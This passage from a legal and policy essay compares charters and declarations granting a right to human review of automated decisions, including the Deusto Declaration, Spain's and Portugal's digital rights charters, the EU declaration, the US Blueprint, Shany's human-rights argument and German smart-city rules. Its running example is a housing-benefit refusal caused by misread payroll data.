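The biggest difference is that the sentence has none of Article 22's three exceptions and applies to favourable and unfavourable decisions alike. Ms Varga, whose travel refund was misread, would be entitled to human involvement in the decision, and so would her neighbour, whose data are correct and who only wants the €140 to arrive quickly.

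The Deusto wording may be narrower than Article 22 in one respect. Article 22 requires either a legal effect or a similarly significant one, whereas the Deusto sentence joins "personal development" and "rights" with "and", so a strict reader could require an effect on both. A wrong parking fine affects a driver's rights but hardly their personal development. The drafters probably did not intend to require both, since the declaration's next sentence mentions only rights and freedoms.

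That second sentence begins with "therefore" and requires people to review any automated decision that affects rights and freedoms. It fits poorly with the first, because if nobody may take a decision by automated means alone, there should be no such decisions to review.

The first sentence can be read as a real ban, with the second adding protection for decisions that software made in part, such as a score that a caseworker signed. Alternatively, review can be read as the way to satisfy the first sentence, so that software may decide as long as a person can look at the case afterwards. The word "therefore" and the legal sense of "instancia" favour the second reading. So does the English version, because entitling individuals "to have" a decision reviewed sounds like giving them something to request.

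The choice greatly affects a city's budget. If 5,000 people apply for housing benefit in a year and reviewing a file properly takes twenty minutes, having a person decide every case takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time post. If the city reviews a file only when a refused applicant asks, and 100 of 1,000 refused applicants do, it needs about 33 hours. Green criticises this second arrangement.

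On either reading, the declaration does not require the reviewer to be independent, to have access to the evidence or to answer within any period. It does not state that the reviewer may change the result, although "last instance" seems to imply that power. The word "exclusively" raises the same doubt as "solely" in Article 22. If a caseworker's signature is enough to make a decision not exclusively automated, the first sentence does not cover Ms Varga, whose caseworker has four minutes per file. The second sentence might still help her, since it covers "any" automated decision and does not repeat "exclusively".

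### Knowing the logic behind the decision

The preceding right on the list concerns transparency and responsibility in the use of algorithms. It entitles everyone to meaningful information about the logic applied in decisions and about how the processing of their data could affect them. The wording is very close to Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR. The preamble praises the GDPR as a whole without citing any article.

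The Spanish text usefully adds decision-making "apoyada en algoritmos" (supported by algorithms), which includes decision support. Because the score supported the decision, the city would have to explain the logic even if the caseworker really weighed the evidence. Under the GDPR, the applicant would lose that explanation because of the caseworker's involvement.

Ms Varga would learn from a general account of the logic that software had played a part, but not that it had used an income of €1,700. She might get that figure through the declaration's separate right to privacy, which gives people control over how others use their data. The declaration contains no express right to have a wrong figure corrected.

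The same right makes companies and public administrations responsible for decisions they make using algorithms, so a city could not blame its software supplier for a wrong refusal. The wording is less helpful against companies that only calculate scores, because they can reply, as SCHUFA did, that their customers make the decisions.

The two rights complement each other, since one gives a person enough information to suspect a mistake and the other gives them someone to take it to. Another right on the list extends this to online speech by protecting people against unlawful limits on expression, including through automatic filtering and blocking. If a filter deletes someone's post, that is an automated decision affecting a freedom, so that person could ask for a human to review it.

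### Fifteen rights in the same order

Igor Calzada studies smart cities, which use sensors, data and software to run public services. In an article on Barcelona written after the city's May 2019 elections, Calzada, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, offered an "exploratory list" of 15 digital rights. The eighth is a right to a last human instance in "expert-based" decision-making.

Calzada's 15 rights match Deusto's 16 in the same order, except that his list lacks the right to privacy. Both lists also use the unusual label "impartiality" on the internet for what English writers normally call net neutrality. Calzada's "last human instance" matches the Spanish title word for word, whereas the university's own English version does not.

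Two people are very unlikely to have produced this sequence independently, but the documents do not show who borrowed from whom. The Deusto text has no notes or references. Calzada's article credits the list to his own earlier work, "Calzada 2018b", and does not include Deusto in its references.

"Calzada 2018b" is Calzada (2018), in *Deciphering Smart City Citizenship*, an article in a Basque studies journal, the *Revista Internacional de los Estudios Vascos*. The year suggests that it could predate the declaration, but its history is less tidy:

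- An Oxford web page lists the article by Calzada as published on 1 January 2018, without page numbers. This looks like a date that someone entered when only the year was known.
- The 2019 article on Barcelona gives its pages as "00-00", the usual placeholder for an article that has not yet received its final page numbers.
- A preprint by Calzada of the same article carries the date 19 December 2019. By then it had its final page numbers, 42 to 81.

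The journal's final pagination probably came after the declaration, although Calzada may have finished a manuscript, including the list, much earlier. The abstract mentions neither a list of rights nor Deusto. Calzada may have used the declaration, the drafters in Bilbao may have seen his work, or both may have drawn on a third text. Some contact is plausible because the university and the journal are both Basque, but this doesn't prove it.

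The June 2019 conference paper *Barcelona's grassroots-led urban experimentation* (Calzada and Almirall, 2019) described Barcelona as leading towards priorities centred on "16 digital rights". The Deusto Declaration also has 16 rights, but the paper does not list its 16 or mention the university. The declaration it does discuss, from the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, has only five principles, so the source of the number is unclear.

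### From "instance" to "oversight"

*Data Spaces and Democracy* (Calzada, 2019), published in the *RSA Journal* that year, listed the same 15 rights. It gave no source for them and did not explain "expert-based". Calzada's book on smart city citizenship, published in October 2020, has a chapter on citizens' digital rights (Calzada, 2020). The 2021 article on digital rights in smart cities takes its version of the list from that book.

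| Text | Wording | Number of rights | Source given for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Deusto, Spanish, 2018 | "última instancia humana en las decisiones de sistemas expertos" | 16 | None |
| University of Deusto, English | "ultimately supported by an actual person in decisions made by expert systems" | 16 | None |
| Calzada, on Barcelona, 2019 | "last human instance in the expert-based decision-making processes" | 15 | "Calzada 2018b" |
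| Calzada, *RSA Journal*, 2019 | "last human instance in expert-based decision-making processes" | 15 | None |
| Calzada, on digital rights, 2021 | "last human oversight in expert-based decision-making processes" | 14 | His 2020 book |

The 2021 version drops digital literacy and replaces "instance" with "oversight". The two words describe different jobs. Ms Varga could take her refusal to an instance, but an official can oversee the software without opening her file. Calzada did not comment on the change. The word "last" fits oversight poorly, since supervision continues for as long as the system runs.

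Calzada also did not test the right with the cities he studied. His 2021 article compares four lists of digital rights, and only his own includes a final human say. But he based his survey, a questionnaire answered by representatives of 13 cities, on the coalition's five rights. These include transparency, accountability and non-discrimination of algorithms but no right to a human decision, so the answers cannot show whether any of the cities understood or supported one.

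### Who or what is the expert?

In the Deusto text, "expert" refers to software. The right's title uses the term "expert systems", and both sentences beneath it refer to automated processing or automated decisions. Read strictly, the title alone could exclude statistical scores, but the sentences cover automated processing by any technique. The University of Deusto seems to attach little importance to the term, since in *Ética y tecnología* it shortens the name to the right to a last human instance in decision-making and does not mention expert systems.

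Calzada's version has no explanatory sentences, so readers have only the title to interpret. An "expert-based" process can just as easily be one that relies on human specialists. Suppose three doctors examine a man's claim for a disability pension and find him fit for work, without using any software. Calzada's wording, taken literally, applies to their decision, although the Deusto right does not.

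The right could then help him only by giving him recourse to someone above the specialists, as with the housing panel that uses no software. The adjacent right to transparency would also be of no use, because there is no algorithm whose logic the doctors could disclose. He would need to see their notes and medical reasoning, and to know of any connection they have with the pension fund. Medical and administrative law already deal with such things, for example through second opinions and appeals.

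The context of Calzada's list strongly suggests that the phrase refers to software, since he calls the items digital rights and the preceding item concerns the use of algorithms. The simplest explanation for "expert-based" is that it loosely translates "sistemas expertos", but this assumes he was working from a Spanish text, and his references do not show that he was.

Calzada does not defend the wider reading, although some of his arguments could support it. He wants citizens to be decision-makers and not just providers of data, and he complains that opaque algorithms make things worse in city governments that are already opaque. A reader could conclude that people need protection from planners and consultants as well as from their software, but the remedies Calzada proposes are mostly about who owns data and platforms.

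The French commission of 1975 came closer to this when it warned about the specialists behind complex planning models, but it wanted disclosure from them and did not propose a right of appeal against experts as such.

There is a respectable case for letting ordinary people overrule specialists, as juries sometimes do, but including that power in this right would make the right harder to apply. The Deusto wording avoids a dispute in which an authority could claim that its panel of experts already provides the last human instance, and an applicant could claim that the panel is what the right protects people from.

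### An earlier charter for platforms

Two years before Deusto, researchers in SmartSociety, an EU-funded project, drafted a comparable rule without using the word "expert". They were concerned with online platforms such as Uber and Airbnb, which use algorithms to manage very large numbers of people with few staff. In *A Social Charter for Smart Platforms*, Hartswood, Anderson and colleagues (2016) wrote that platforms should never exclude someone on the basis of a purely automated mechanism, and that people should have a right to appeal when automated systems judge what they do.

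A footnote states that the rule follows Article 15(1) of the 1995 directive, so its origin is much easier to establish than that of Deusto's ninth right. The charter is narrower than the directive because it applies only to platforms, but its rule on exclusion is stricter because it has no exceptions and does not depend on an evaluation of personal aspects. If software locked out a driver over a supposedly false address, he would not have to show that it had assessed his reliability or conduct.

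The charter also separates the ban on automated decisions from the right to appeal them, which the Deusto Declaration combines. Software alone may not exclude a driver, but it may give him a poor rating, which he can then appeal. This puts human effort where the harm is greatest, since a driver loses his income the day he loses his account but can usually keep working while he disputes a rating.

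Hartswood and colleagues wanted grievance procedures for exclusions and disputes, preferably with a third party to ensure impartiality. They also thought experienced members of the platform's community should ideally help design and carry out disciplinary procedures. The Deusto Declaration requires only "people", who could be colleagues of those who installed the software.

The transparency duties are also more practical. Platform owners should disclose which parts of the service run on algorithms and briefly explain, in lay terms, what each algorithm is for, how it works, how they trained it and what data it uses. To protect commercial secrets or users' privacy, they may disclose less detail or let a trusted third party carry out an audit. They must also make clear when a user is dealing with a bot, so someone who appeals to "customer support" should know whether a person is reading the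 message. Neither Deusto nor Calzada addresses this.

The charter still leaves a familiar gap by not defining "purely automated", so a platform could employ someone to click "confirm" on every exclusion its software proposes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument from Uber about its drivers' accounts, but the charter gives an excluded driver no recourse to a court. Its authors called it a "living document", left comments on the privacy section unresolved and hoped it would lead to enforceable rules.

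### What became of the declaration

The University of Deusto pledged to promote the 16 rights within its own sphere and to encourage debate about their possible adoption by the relevant authorities. The first part of the pledge could have practical effects. For example, if the university used software to rank scholarship applications, a rejected student could cite the ninth right in a complaint to the university. However, the declaration does not specify which office should receive the complaint or what happens if nobody replies.

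The university's own account in *Ética y tecnología* counts the declaration among its initiatives with public impact but names no public body that has adopted or applied it. Spain's government published a charter of digital rights in 2021. The declaration came first and could have influenced the charter, but showing that would require an acknowledgement or distinctive shared wording.

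## National and regional charters of digital rights

Governments and parliaments have also written charters of digital rights, the earliest of which predate the Deusto Declaration. These charters mostly restate familiar rights for life online and add newer ones, such as net neutrality or a right to inherit a dead relative's accounts. Shany cites five of them, from Italy, Portugal, Spain, the European Union and the United States, as signs that the right to a human decision is spreading. Their wording differs more than this suggests, and one does not mention a human decision-maker.

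### A ban in Italy, an appeal in Portugal

The jurist Stefano Rodotà chaired the committee that drew up the Italian Chamber of Deputies' *Declaration of Internet Rights* in 2015. Article 8 prohibits basing any court order, administrative order or other decision that could significantly affect someone's private sphere solely on automated processing that aims to establish the person's profile or personality. The ban has no exceptions for contracts or consent, and it applies without anyone having to invoke it. But it keeps two conditions that made the French law of 1978 narrow, since it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and only processing that aims to establish a profile. It also omits the stricter French rule for courts, so a judge could rely on a personality profile as long as something else supported the decision.

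Like the French law, Article 8 would do little for Ms Varga, who lost €140 a month in housing benefit because the city's payroll feed counted a travel refund as wages. The declaration's transparency rules would help her more. Anyone who uses algorithms or probabilistic techniques on a person must disclose this, and the person may object to being profiled. Before the city decided anything, Ms Varga could therefore object to being scored. She could also ask for her data, find the wrong income figure of €1,700 and have it corrected.

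The declaration is soft law, so all this depends on the city choosing to comply. WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, reported that the draft was open to public comment for five months and drew 590 opinions. Rodotà told the press that the result had cultural and political value but no legal value. Its promoters hoped it would feed into later laws, "from national legislation to international treaties", according to Inter Press Service's *Italy Joins Internet Rights ‘Club’* (2015). The constitutional lawyers Pollicino and Bassini thought the final version exposed the limits of the attempt to give internet rights a constitutional basis.

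Portugal's charter has legal force, unlike Italy's, though Shany describes it as non-binding. The Assembleia da República's *Carta Portuguesa de Direitos Humanos na Era Digital* (2021) is an ordinary statute, Law 27/2021, which took effect that July. In 2022 the parliament cut back the charter's disputed article on disinformation but did not change the article on AI.

That article covers decisions with a significant impact made "mediante o uso de algoritmos" (by using algorithms). The people concerned must receive notice of the decision and be able to appeal it, and the decision must be open to audit. The article does not contain the word "solely", so the caseworker's signature would not exclude Ms Varga's refusal.

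The article does not specify who hears the appeal. In practice a person probably would, since Portuguese officials and judges are human, but the charter leaves the procedure to other laws. Read literally, the article also requires the city only to communicate the decision, so a letter that never mentions the algorithm might be enough. Another article gives people a right to communicate with the decision-makers in public administration and to have personal assistance where a procedure is entirely digital, though the person assisting may have no power over the outcome.

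Portugal's most useful addition is to let people defend the charter through "popular action", a kind of lawsuit that individuals and associations can bring on behalf of a wider group. A tenants' association could in principle sue for every applicant whose refund the city misread, including those who never suspected a mistake.

### What Spain's charter promises

The Spanish government's *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2021) is longer and more detailed than either. An advisory group of lawyers and other specialists prepared it, although according to a footnote, its members did not all agree with every proposal. The charter mentions neither the University of Deusto nor a "last human instance", so its text does not support the idea that the Deusto Declaration influenced it.

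The Spanish charter's general rule on automated decisions is in its section on AI. Everyone has the right to request human supervision and intervention, and to contest automated decisions by AI systems that have effects in their "esfera personal y patrimonial" (personal and financial sphere), even if those effects are not significant. This is a cautious form of human review on request, because the charter only lets people ask for human intervention, while Article 22 of the GDPR lets them "obtain" it in some cases. The charter also does not define AI, so the city could argue that the benefits office's four fixed rules are ordinary software. If that argument succeeded, the right would not cover the refusal that most resembles the work of an old expert system.

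The section on public administration is more inventive. It gives people four rights when an authority uses AI:

- Decisions must respect good administration and the ethical principles for AI.
- People can learn, for each procedure, which data the system uses, its margin of error, its scope and whether it decides or only advises.
- They can obtain reasons in understandable language, covering the relevant law, the technology and how the authority applied its criteria to the case.
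- Discretionary decisions are for people to make, unless a legal rule provides for automated ones with adequate safeguards.

The second and third rights would serve Ms Varga well. The city would have to tell her that a model had scored her file using payroll data, and how often the model was wrong. It would also have to give reasons that apply the criteria to her case, which would almost certainly have to mention the income of €1,700. These duties also cover systems that only advise, so the city could not avoid them by saying that a caseworker made the decision.

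The fourth right is the closest the charter comes to a ban, and it covers discretionary decisions, in which the law leaves the authority a choice. The housing benefit is not discretionary, because anyone who meets the conditions must get it. If the city also had a hardship fund from which it "may" help families in difficulty, the charter would reserve those decisions to people unless a legal rule provided for automation. The distinction is sensible, since rules can settle whether a family meets fixed conditions, but someone has to weigh the circumstances when the law leaves a choice. The exception is wide, though, because a government can often make such a rule by decree.

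Under the Spanish charter's right to reasons, the person concerned is also entitled to an explanation when an official departs from what the software proposed. Spanish authorities already have to give reasons when they depart from the opinion of an advisory body, and the charter in effect treats software as such a body. This protects an applicant whom the model would have approved but an official turned down out of prejudice. It could also make rubber-stamping worse, because a caseworker with four minutes per file has less work if she agrees with the score than if she has to explain why she ignored it.

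Authorities must also identify the body responsible for what they do online, and assess the impact on digital rights when they design algorithms for automated or "semi-automated" decisions. They must offer an alternative in the physical world to people who cannot or do not want to use digital services, unless the law requires those people to use them. This alternative does not guarantee a human decision, because a clerk at an office counter may type the application into the same software.

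In health care, AI that assists diagnosis may not limit the free clinical judgement of medical staff. This right to the last word belongs to the doctor, so a patient who thought the software was right and the doctor wrong could not use it.

### What Spain has done with it

The charter is not law ("no tiene carácter normativo"). ESMARTCITY (2021), a Spanish trade website, reported that the government adopted it as a framework to guide future legislation, and that this met a milestone in Spain's post-pandemic recovery plan. The last section commits the government to take suitable measures to make the charter effective, but it does not list those measures or set a deadline.

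The public-law scholars Cerrillo, Gamero and colleagues (2020) warned during the public consultation, in *Carta de Derechos digitales y sector público*, that parts of the draft looked like legislation and others like a political declaration. They feared that people would form expectations that no court would meet, and they wanted the charter to show which rights already existed and which were new. The draft's stated purpose was partly "prescriptive". The final version uses "assertive" instead, which is more honest, but it still does not consistently separate old rights from new ones.

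Under Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, employers must tell workers' representatives about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. Employees can enforce this rule because it repeats, almost word for word, a May 2021 amendment to Spain's Workers' Statute. The charter reserves discretionary decisions for people in equally firm language, but no such statute supports that provision. Spain's 2015 general law on public administration permits automated acts in which no official directly takes part. It requires the authority to name the bodies responsible for programming and supervising the system and for answering challenges, but it does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation.

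Parliament has since given the charter some effect. The 2022 law on equal treatment cites it and directs public administrations to favour mechanisms that make their algorithms less biased, more transparent and more accountable, where this is technically feasible. The relevant article does not create a right to a human decision. The public agency Red.es has an agreement with the University of Castilla-La Mancha to implement the charter's workplace rights, and Rodríguez Fernández (2025), a professor of labour law there, leads the research.

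The biggest recent advance in transparency came in September 2025, when Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the source code of BOSCO to Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government. Power companies use this program to check who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, and Civio had found that it rejected people who were entitled to one. Civio won by relying on the existing right of access to public information. Spain's digital rights charter leaves access to source code to future legislation.

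### Supervision in Brussels, an opt-out in Washington

The presidents of the European Parliament and the Commission, and the Czech prime minister for the Council, signed the European Union's *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles* (2022). It commits the three institutions to ensuring that algorithmic systems "enable human supervision of all outcomes affecting people's safety and fundamental rights". The commitment is to human oversight rather than human review, and no individual holds a right to it.

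The scope is very broad, since "outcomes" include the score, the two-week freeze on a payment and the refusal. But a system can "enable" supervision that nobody carries out. If the city's software had a screen where an official could inspect and stop refusals, it would arguably comply even if the official never opened it. The institutions chose firmer language for employment, promising that human oversight "is guaranteed in important decisions affecting workers". They also promise adequate transparency about algorithms and that people will know when they are interacting with one.

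CCR Voices, a website on communication rights, describes the commitment in quotation marks as a "right to a human decision," but those words are not in the declaration. Such paraphrases make the charters look more alike than they are.

The declaration does not change existing law. It is meant to guide policymakers and be a reference point for businesses, according to the European Parliament's *EU institutions endorse declaration on digital rights and principles*. The European Commission monitors how member states apply it and publishes the findings each year with its report on the "Digital Decade", the EU's programme of digital targets for 2030. The declaration is therefore followed up more actively than Italy's, but the annual report does not reopen individual cases.

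Two months earlier, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). It has five principles for automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to important services. Under the fifth, people should be able to opt out "where appropriate" before a decision is made, and afterwards to reach a person who can "quickly consider and remedy problems".

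It is also clearer than the European charters about what the reviewer must be able to do. The reviewer must be able to "remedy" a problem, which means having the power to change the result, and to do so "quickly", which matters to a tenant whose rent is due. The right to opt out is less certain because it applies only where "appropriate", which depends on what people can reasonably expect in the circumstances. A city could refuse an opt-out by arguing that nobody expects a caseworker to check simple arithmetic by hand.

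A separate principle entitles people to know that an automated system is in use and how it contributed to the outcome. According to a summary by the legal publisher JD Supra, explanations should be technically valid, meaningful and useful to the person, and more detailed where the risk is higher.

The Blueprint was never binding. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) reported that senior officials expected enforcement to happen sector by sector. For example, they expected the housing department to investigate algorithmic discrimination in housing prices. The document is now in the Biden White House's online archive.

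| Charter | Who holds the right | Decisions covered | What the human must do | Transparency | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2015 | Anyone affected | Significant decisions based solely on a profile | Take some part in the decision | Disclosure of algorithms and processing methods | None |
| Portugal, 2021 | Anyone affected | Significant decisions made using algorithms | Not stated | Notice of the decision, audit | Statute |
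| Spain, 2021 | Everyone | Automated decisions by AI; discretionary decisions by authorities | Supervise and intervene on request; make discretionary decisions | Data, error margin, role of the system, reasons | None, but a later law refers to it |
| EU, 2022 | Nobody individually | Outcomes affecting safety or fundamental rights; important decisions about workers | Supervise | Notice of AI, "adequate" transparency | None, annual monitoring |
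| US, 2022 | The American public | Automated systems with meaningful effects | Take over after an opt-out; remedy problems | Notice and explanation | None, archived |

### Two private drafts and a treaty

In late 2016 a group convened by the ZEIT-Stiftung, a foundation in Hamburg, proposed a charter of digital fundamental rights for the EU. Under its article on algorithms, nobody should be subject to automated decisions that greatly affect their lives. Anyone harmed by an automated procedure could demand disclosure, review and a decision by a human. The group wanted the charter to bind companies as well as states, but the EU has not adopted it.

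The Public Voice, a coalition of civil-society organisations, issued its Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Brussels in October 2018, a month before the Deusto Declaration. The guidelines give everyone a right to "a final determination made by a person", the plainest statement of a final human say in any of these documents. The right has no exceptions and applies however minor the decision, so it would cover a €5 library fine as well as a prison sentence. The guidelines also include a right to know the factors and logic behind a decision, and a duty to shut down a system once humans can no longer control it.

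The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which its member states and several others negotiated and concluded in May 2024, is a treaty binding on states that ratify it. Shany's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* explains that the convention requires states to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations and sets out principles that include dignity, transparency, oversight and accountability. The convention does not contain a right to a human decision.

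Its rules on remedies are more concrete. Where an AI system could significantly affect someone's human rights, the state must ensure that the person can get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and can complain to a competent authority. "Substantially informed" includes decision support, so it would cover the signed-off score. The convention applies fully to public authorities and those acting for them, but states have more freedom in how they deal with other private companies.

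An earlier Council of Europe document, the 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, goes further for courts, though it is soft law. According to *Human Review of Automated Decision*, it calls for a competent court to hear the case if someone requests review.

### Shany's case for a new human right

Shany thinks these texts, together with data protection law, show a new human right emerging. A legal right has to have three features to be a human right:

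- **Universality.** It belongs to every human being.
- **Inalienability.** It does not depend on a person's status or conduct, so nobody can lose it, although the state may restrict it to protect others or an important public interest.
- **State duties.** States must respect it and protect people from violations by others, including technology companies.

No existing version of the right fully meets these conditions. In a later article, *How far can you go?*, Shany (2025) calls the rights in the GDPR and similar regional laws "human rights-like". They are not meant to protect everyone in the world or to rank above most other legal interests, and human rights courts do not supervise them. Shany argues that the right is moving toward becoming a human right, because lawmakers now put it into documents with constitutional titles, such as charters and bills of rights, and defend it with the kinds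 of reasons that supporters of earlier human rights gave.

Besides the moral reasons, lawmakers cite a practical problem, the rapid spread of AI into areas such as police facial recognition and court rulings. Shany concedes that lawmakers seldom claim broad political support, but he expects this to change because the right has also appeared outside Europe. China's 2021 law on personal information, for example, lets people reject a decision that significantly affects them if it was made solely by automated means.

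Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, calls these criteria mostly descriptive, because they record how people have justified new rights in the past. A right that meets them may have good prospects of recognition without being a good idea.

Here Shany relies mainly on an argument from dignity. The power to decide another person's fate implies a hierarchy, and some people may feel that a decision by a machine places the machine above them. Being able to take the matter to another human confirms their standing. This argument is persuasive for a prisoner seeking release but weaker for the housing benefit, where a caseworker who gives Ms Varga four minutes may make her feel no more respected than the software did. Shany also accepts that some people would rather have a machine decide. If the aim is to respect how people want to be treated, an opt-out is better than a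 ban.

### Do existing rights suffice?

Spain's digital rights charter states that it does not try to create new fundamental rights. Eurasia Review's *European Commission Puts Forth EU’s Values And Principles For The Digital Age* reported that the draft EU declaration would not add any either, because fundamental rights already apply online. However, Díez Estella and Oliver Garcia (2023), in *La nueva Carta de Derechos Digitales en España*, see the Spanish charter and recent EU regulations as a "digital constitutionalism" that leads towards new rights.

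If Ms Varga can appeal to a tribunal that looks at her payslip, she will get her €140 under the ordinary right to an effective remedy. A right to a human decision would make a difference only if the software was right. If she really does earn €1,700, a tribunal would have nothing to correct, but the right would still entitle her to have a person consider her case. Anyone who values the right only as a way of catching errors would not need it here. Shany also values it for dignity and participation, whereas Huq would prefer the more accurate decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

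Shany's main reply is that the existing rights do not fit. He finds that the first three principles of the US Blueprint overlap with established human rights and that the fourth, on notice and explanation, derives from them, but that the fifth goes further. Privacy is the usual proposed legal basis, but replacing a clerk with an algorithm does not in itself intrude further into anyone's private life, since the city knows Ms Varga's income in both cases.

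Shany finds some support in the SCHUFA case on credit scores. The advocate general, who advises the EU Court of Justice, linked the protection against automated decisions to the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court's judgment did not mention the Charter. Shany suggests that the judges may have doubted whether the Charter extended that far. They may instead have found the GDPR sufficient to decide the case.

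A related objection is that new rights dilute old ones. If every reasonable demand becomes a human right, the term loses its force, and campaigning for a new right can suggest that existing treaties do not cover the problem. Between 2010 and 2022, states in the UN General Assembly recognised only two new human rights by resolution, one to water and sanitation and one to a healthy environment. The digital charters use the term "right" much more freely. Spain's has 28 sections and covers digital inheritance and the use of pseudonyms as well as human intervention.

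Shany takes this worry seriously but argues that adding new claims to old rights has the same effect. Courts and other bodies have already extended the right to privacy to cover police searches, reputation, air pollution and forced evictions. He calls the result a "mega-human right", too broad to give clear guidance. A separate right to a human decision would at least have a definite subject, but this is a good answer only if its supporters can agree on what the right requires.

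The five charters do not so far agree on a single right to a human decision. Shany himself writes that the right's content is still in flux, and *The right to human decision* adds that the line between a human and an AI decision will blur further as people and software decide together. The charters agree more about transparency than about the human's role. All five require some disclosure, though Portugal's requires little. Portugal's charter also names no human reviewer, and the other four give the human different roles.

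Shany proposes that the UN Human Rights Council or General Assembly adopt a resolution recognising the right and defining its scope. Its drafters would have to choose among Italy's ban, Spain's right to ask and the American opt-out, or find wording broad enough to cover all three.

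## Smart-city charters and guidelines

A smart city uses sensors, data and software to run its services and to link previously separate systems, such as traffic, energy and water. *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (Gibson, 2026) gives current examples: chatbots answer residents, algorithms select roads to repair, and software drives administrative decisions. Data protection law deals mainly with decisions about individuals, such as refusing someone a benefit. A list of roads to repair affects whole neighbourhoods, but no resident receives an individual decision that a person could review.

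Cities had practical reasons to write their own rules. They buy the software, and residents who have trouble with it often ask them for help. The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *Our Principles & Declaration* calls cities "the closest democratic institutions to the people". The coalition also wants infrastructure under local control, partly because it worries about the concentration of power on the internet.

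### Elected councils in the German charter

Germany's charter for smart cities is BBSR's *Smart City Charta* (2017). The BBSR, a federal research institute for building and urban affairs, published it in May 2017 with the ministry then responsible for the environment and building. This was a year before the GDPR took effect and a year and a half before the Deusto Declaration. Most of the charter concerns planning, broadband, skills and money. The passage on algorithms comes at the end of section 3.2, which is about data, and contains three rules:

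- No new power structures may arise that escape democratic control and endanger people's fundamental rights, security and privacy.
- Algorithms may replace neither democratically elected bodies nor the responsibility of natural or legal persons.
- Authorities must disclose the criteria of automated administrative decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR and the Deusto Declaration's ninth right do not mention elected bodies. Suppose a council has €4 million for road repairs, enough for 40 of the city's 300 damaged streets, and software ranks the streets. If the ranking gives most weight to car traffic, a district where most people take the bus may wait for years. The ranking is not a decision about an individual, so Article 22 does not apply. But weighing heavy traffic against the needs of a poor district is a political choice, and under the German charter it belongs to the council.

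The council could still use the ranking as advice. But if councillors approve the list every year and none of them can explain why a street is at the top, they lose much of their control over the decision even though they still vote on it, like a caseworker who signs off scores. The French commission of 1975 had the same worry about transport models. The charter does not specify how well councillors must understand the software.

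The second rule protects individuals less than it appears to, because a "legal person" is an organisation with rights and duties of its own, such as a company or the municipality itself. In the case of Ms Varga and her misread refund, the city could satisfy the rule by accepting responsibility as an organisation. She could then hold the city to account, even if no employee had ever reviewed her file.

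The duty to disclose criteria assumes that authorities will automate some decisions. It could still help Ms Varga a lot if the city decided her case using the four benefit rules. She would read that the city treats a monthly income below €1,600 as low, and since she earns €1,400, she would know that something had gone wrong. If the city used the statistical score instead, she might learn that the model uses sudden jumps in income and that the city refuses applications at a score of 70, but she could not work out her own score. The charter also does not define "automated", so the city could argue that the duty does not cover a refusal signed by a caseworker.

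Under section 2.2, nobody should have to use digital services. Municipalities must let residents and businesses reach them by non-digital means, and should encourage companies to offer their customers the same. The aim is to include people such as those with disabilities, older people with no experience of digital media and people with limited language skills. Ms Varga could therefore take her payslip to a counter. But the guarantee covers only communication, and the clerk might have no power to change the refusal.

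Under the charter, cities should also choose reversible technologies and test new systems in pilots that they can undo. Reversibility here is mainly technical. For example, open interfaces keep a city from depending on one supplier. A final human say also depends on staff, because a city that has dismissed its caseworkers can switch off the software but has nobody left to decide the cases.

About 70 people from federal and state government, municipalities, research bodies, business and civil society drew up the charter in five workshops between July 2016 and May 2017. Two further workshops included the European Commission, six European cities, Singapore and the national smart-city initiatives of Spain and France. Participants included the digital industry association Bitkom, the trade union federation DGB and the welfare organisation AWO, but no data protection authority. This may help explain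 why the charter is more precise about municipal control of data than about how a resident could challenge a decision.

State secretary Gunther Adler wrote in the foreword that the charter was only a first step and that others had to put it into practice wherever possible. The charter sets no deadlines and does not require municipalities to report on what they have done, so any effect has to come through other rules. For example, it suggests that municipalities in federal states without a transparency law can adopt transparency bylaws specifying which data they make accessible. Unlike the charter, a bylaw that included the criteria for automated decisions would bind the administration.

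### The ability "to question and change"

Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights in November 2018, the same month as the Deusto Declaration. The coalition's declaration criticizes "black box" algorithms that make unaccountable decisions. Under the third of its five principles, everyone should have understandable and accurate information about the technological, algorithmic and AI systems that affect their lives, and the ability "to question and change unfair, biased or discriminatory systems".

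Because the principle does not contain the word "solely", it covers a score that a caseworker signs off as well as the ranking of damaged streets. But it does not guarantee a human decision-maker, and it lets residents question and change the system, not the decision it produced about them.

Human review on request would reach only about five of the 50 households that the city refuses in a year because of misread refunds. A complaint about the system could get the payroll feed repaired for everybody who applies later, but it would not by itself return Ms Varga's €140, because the principle does not require the city to reopen old refusals. A city that wanted to fix both problems would repair the feed and then search its files for the other 49 households.

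The word "change" is also hard to take literally, since a single resident can't rewrite a city's software. It may mean that the city has to respond to a justified complaint, or only that residents can campaign and vote. The principle covers only systems that are unfair, biased or discriminatory. If Ms Varga really earned €1,700 and the software had assessed her correctly, the principle would not entitle her to have a person consider her case, though the Deusto Declaration would.

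In February 2025 the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights issued more specific guidance in *Developing a rights-based AI governance at city level*. New York and Toronto led the work. The paper recommends public registers of AI systems, modelled on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki. It also recommends algorithmic impact assessments, in which a city examines what harm a system could do and to whom, and suggests publishing the results. So far, such assessments exist mostly at national level.

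The most practical advice is to deal with concerns before signing a contract. If a housing department insists from the start that caseworkers must be able to see the income figure behind every score, the supplier has to provide this to win the order. If the department asks two years later, the supplier could charge a lot for the change or refuse to make it.

Human oversight appears only in the description of Toronto's work, as one of several principles behind the city's planned AI policy, register and impact assessments. The coalition does not recommend that a person make or review decisions. Its recommendations mention that residents look to cities for redress, but describe no procedure for it.

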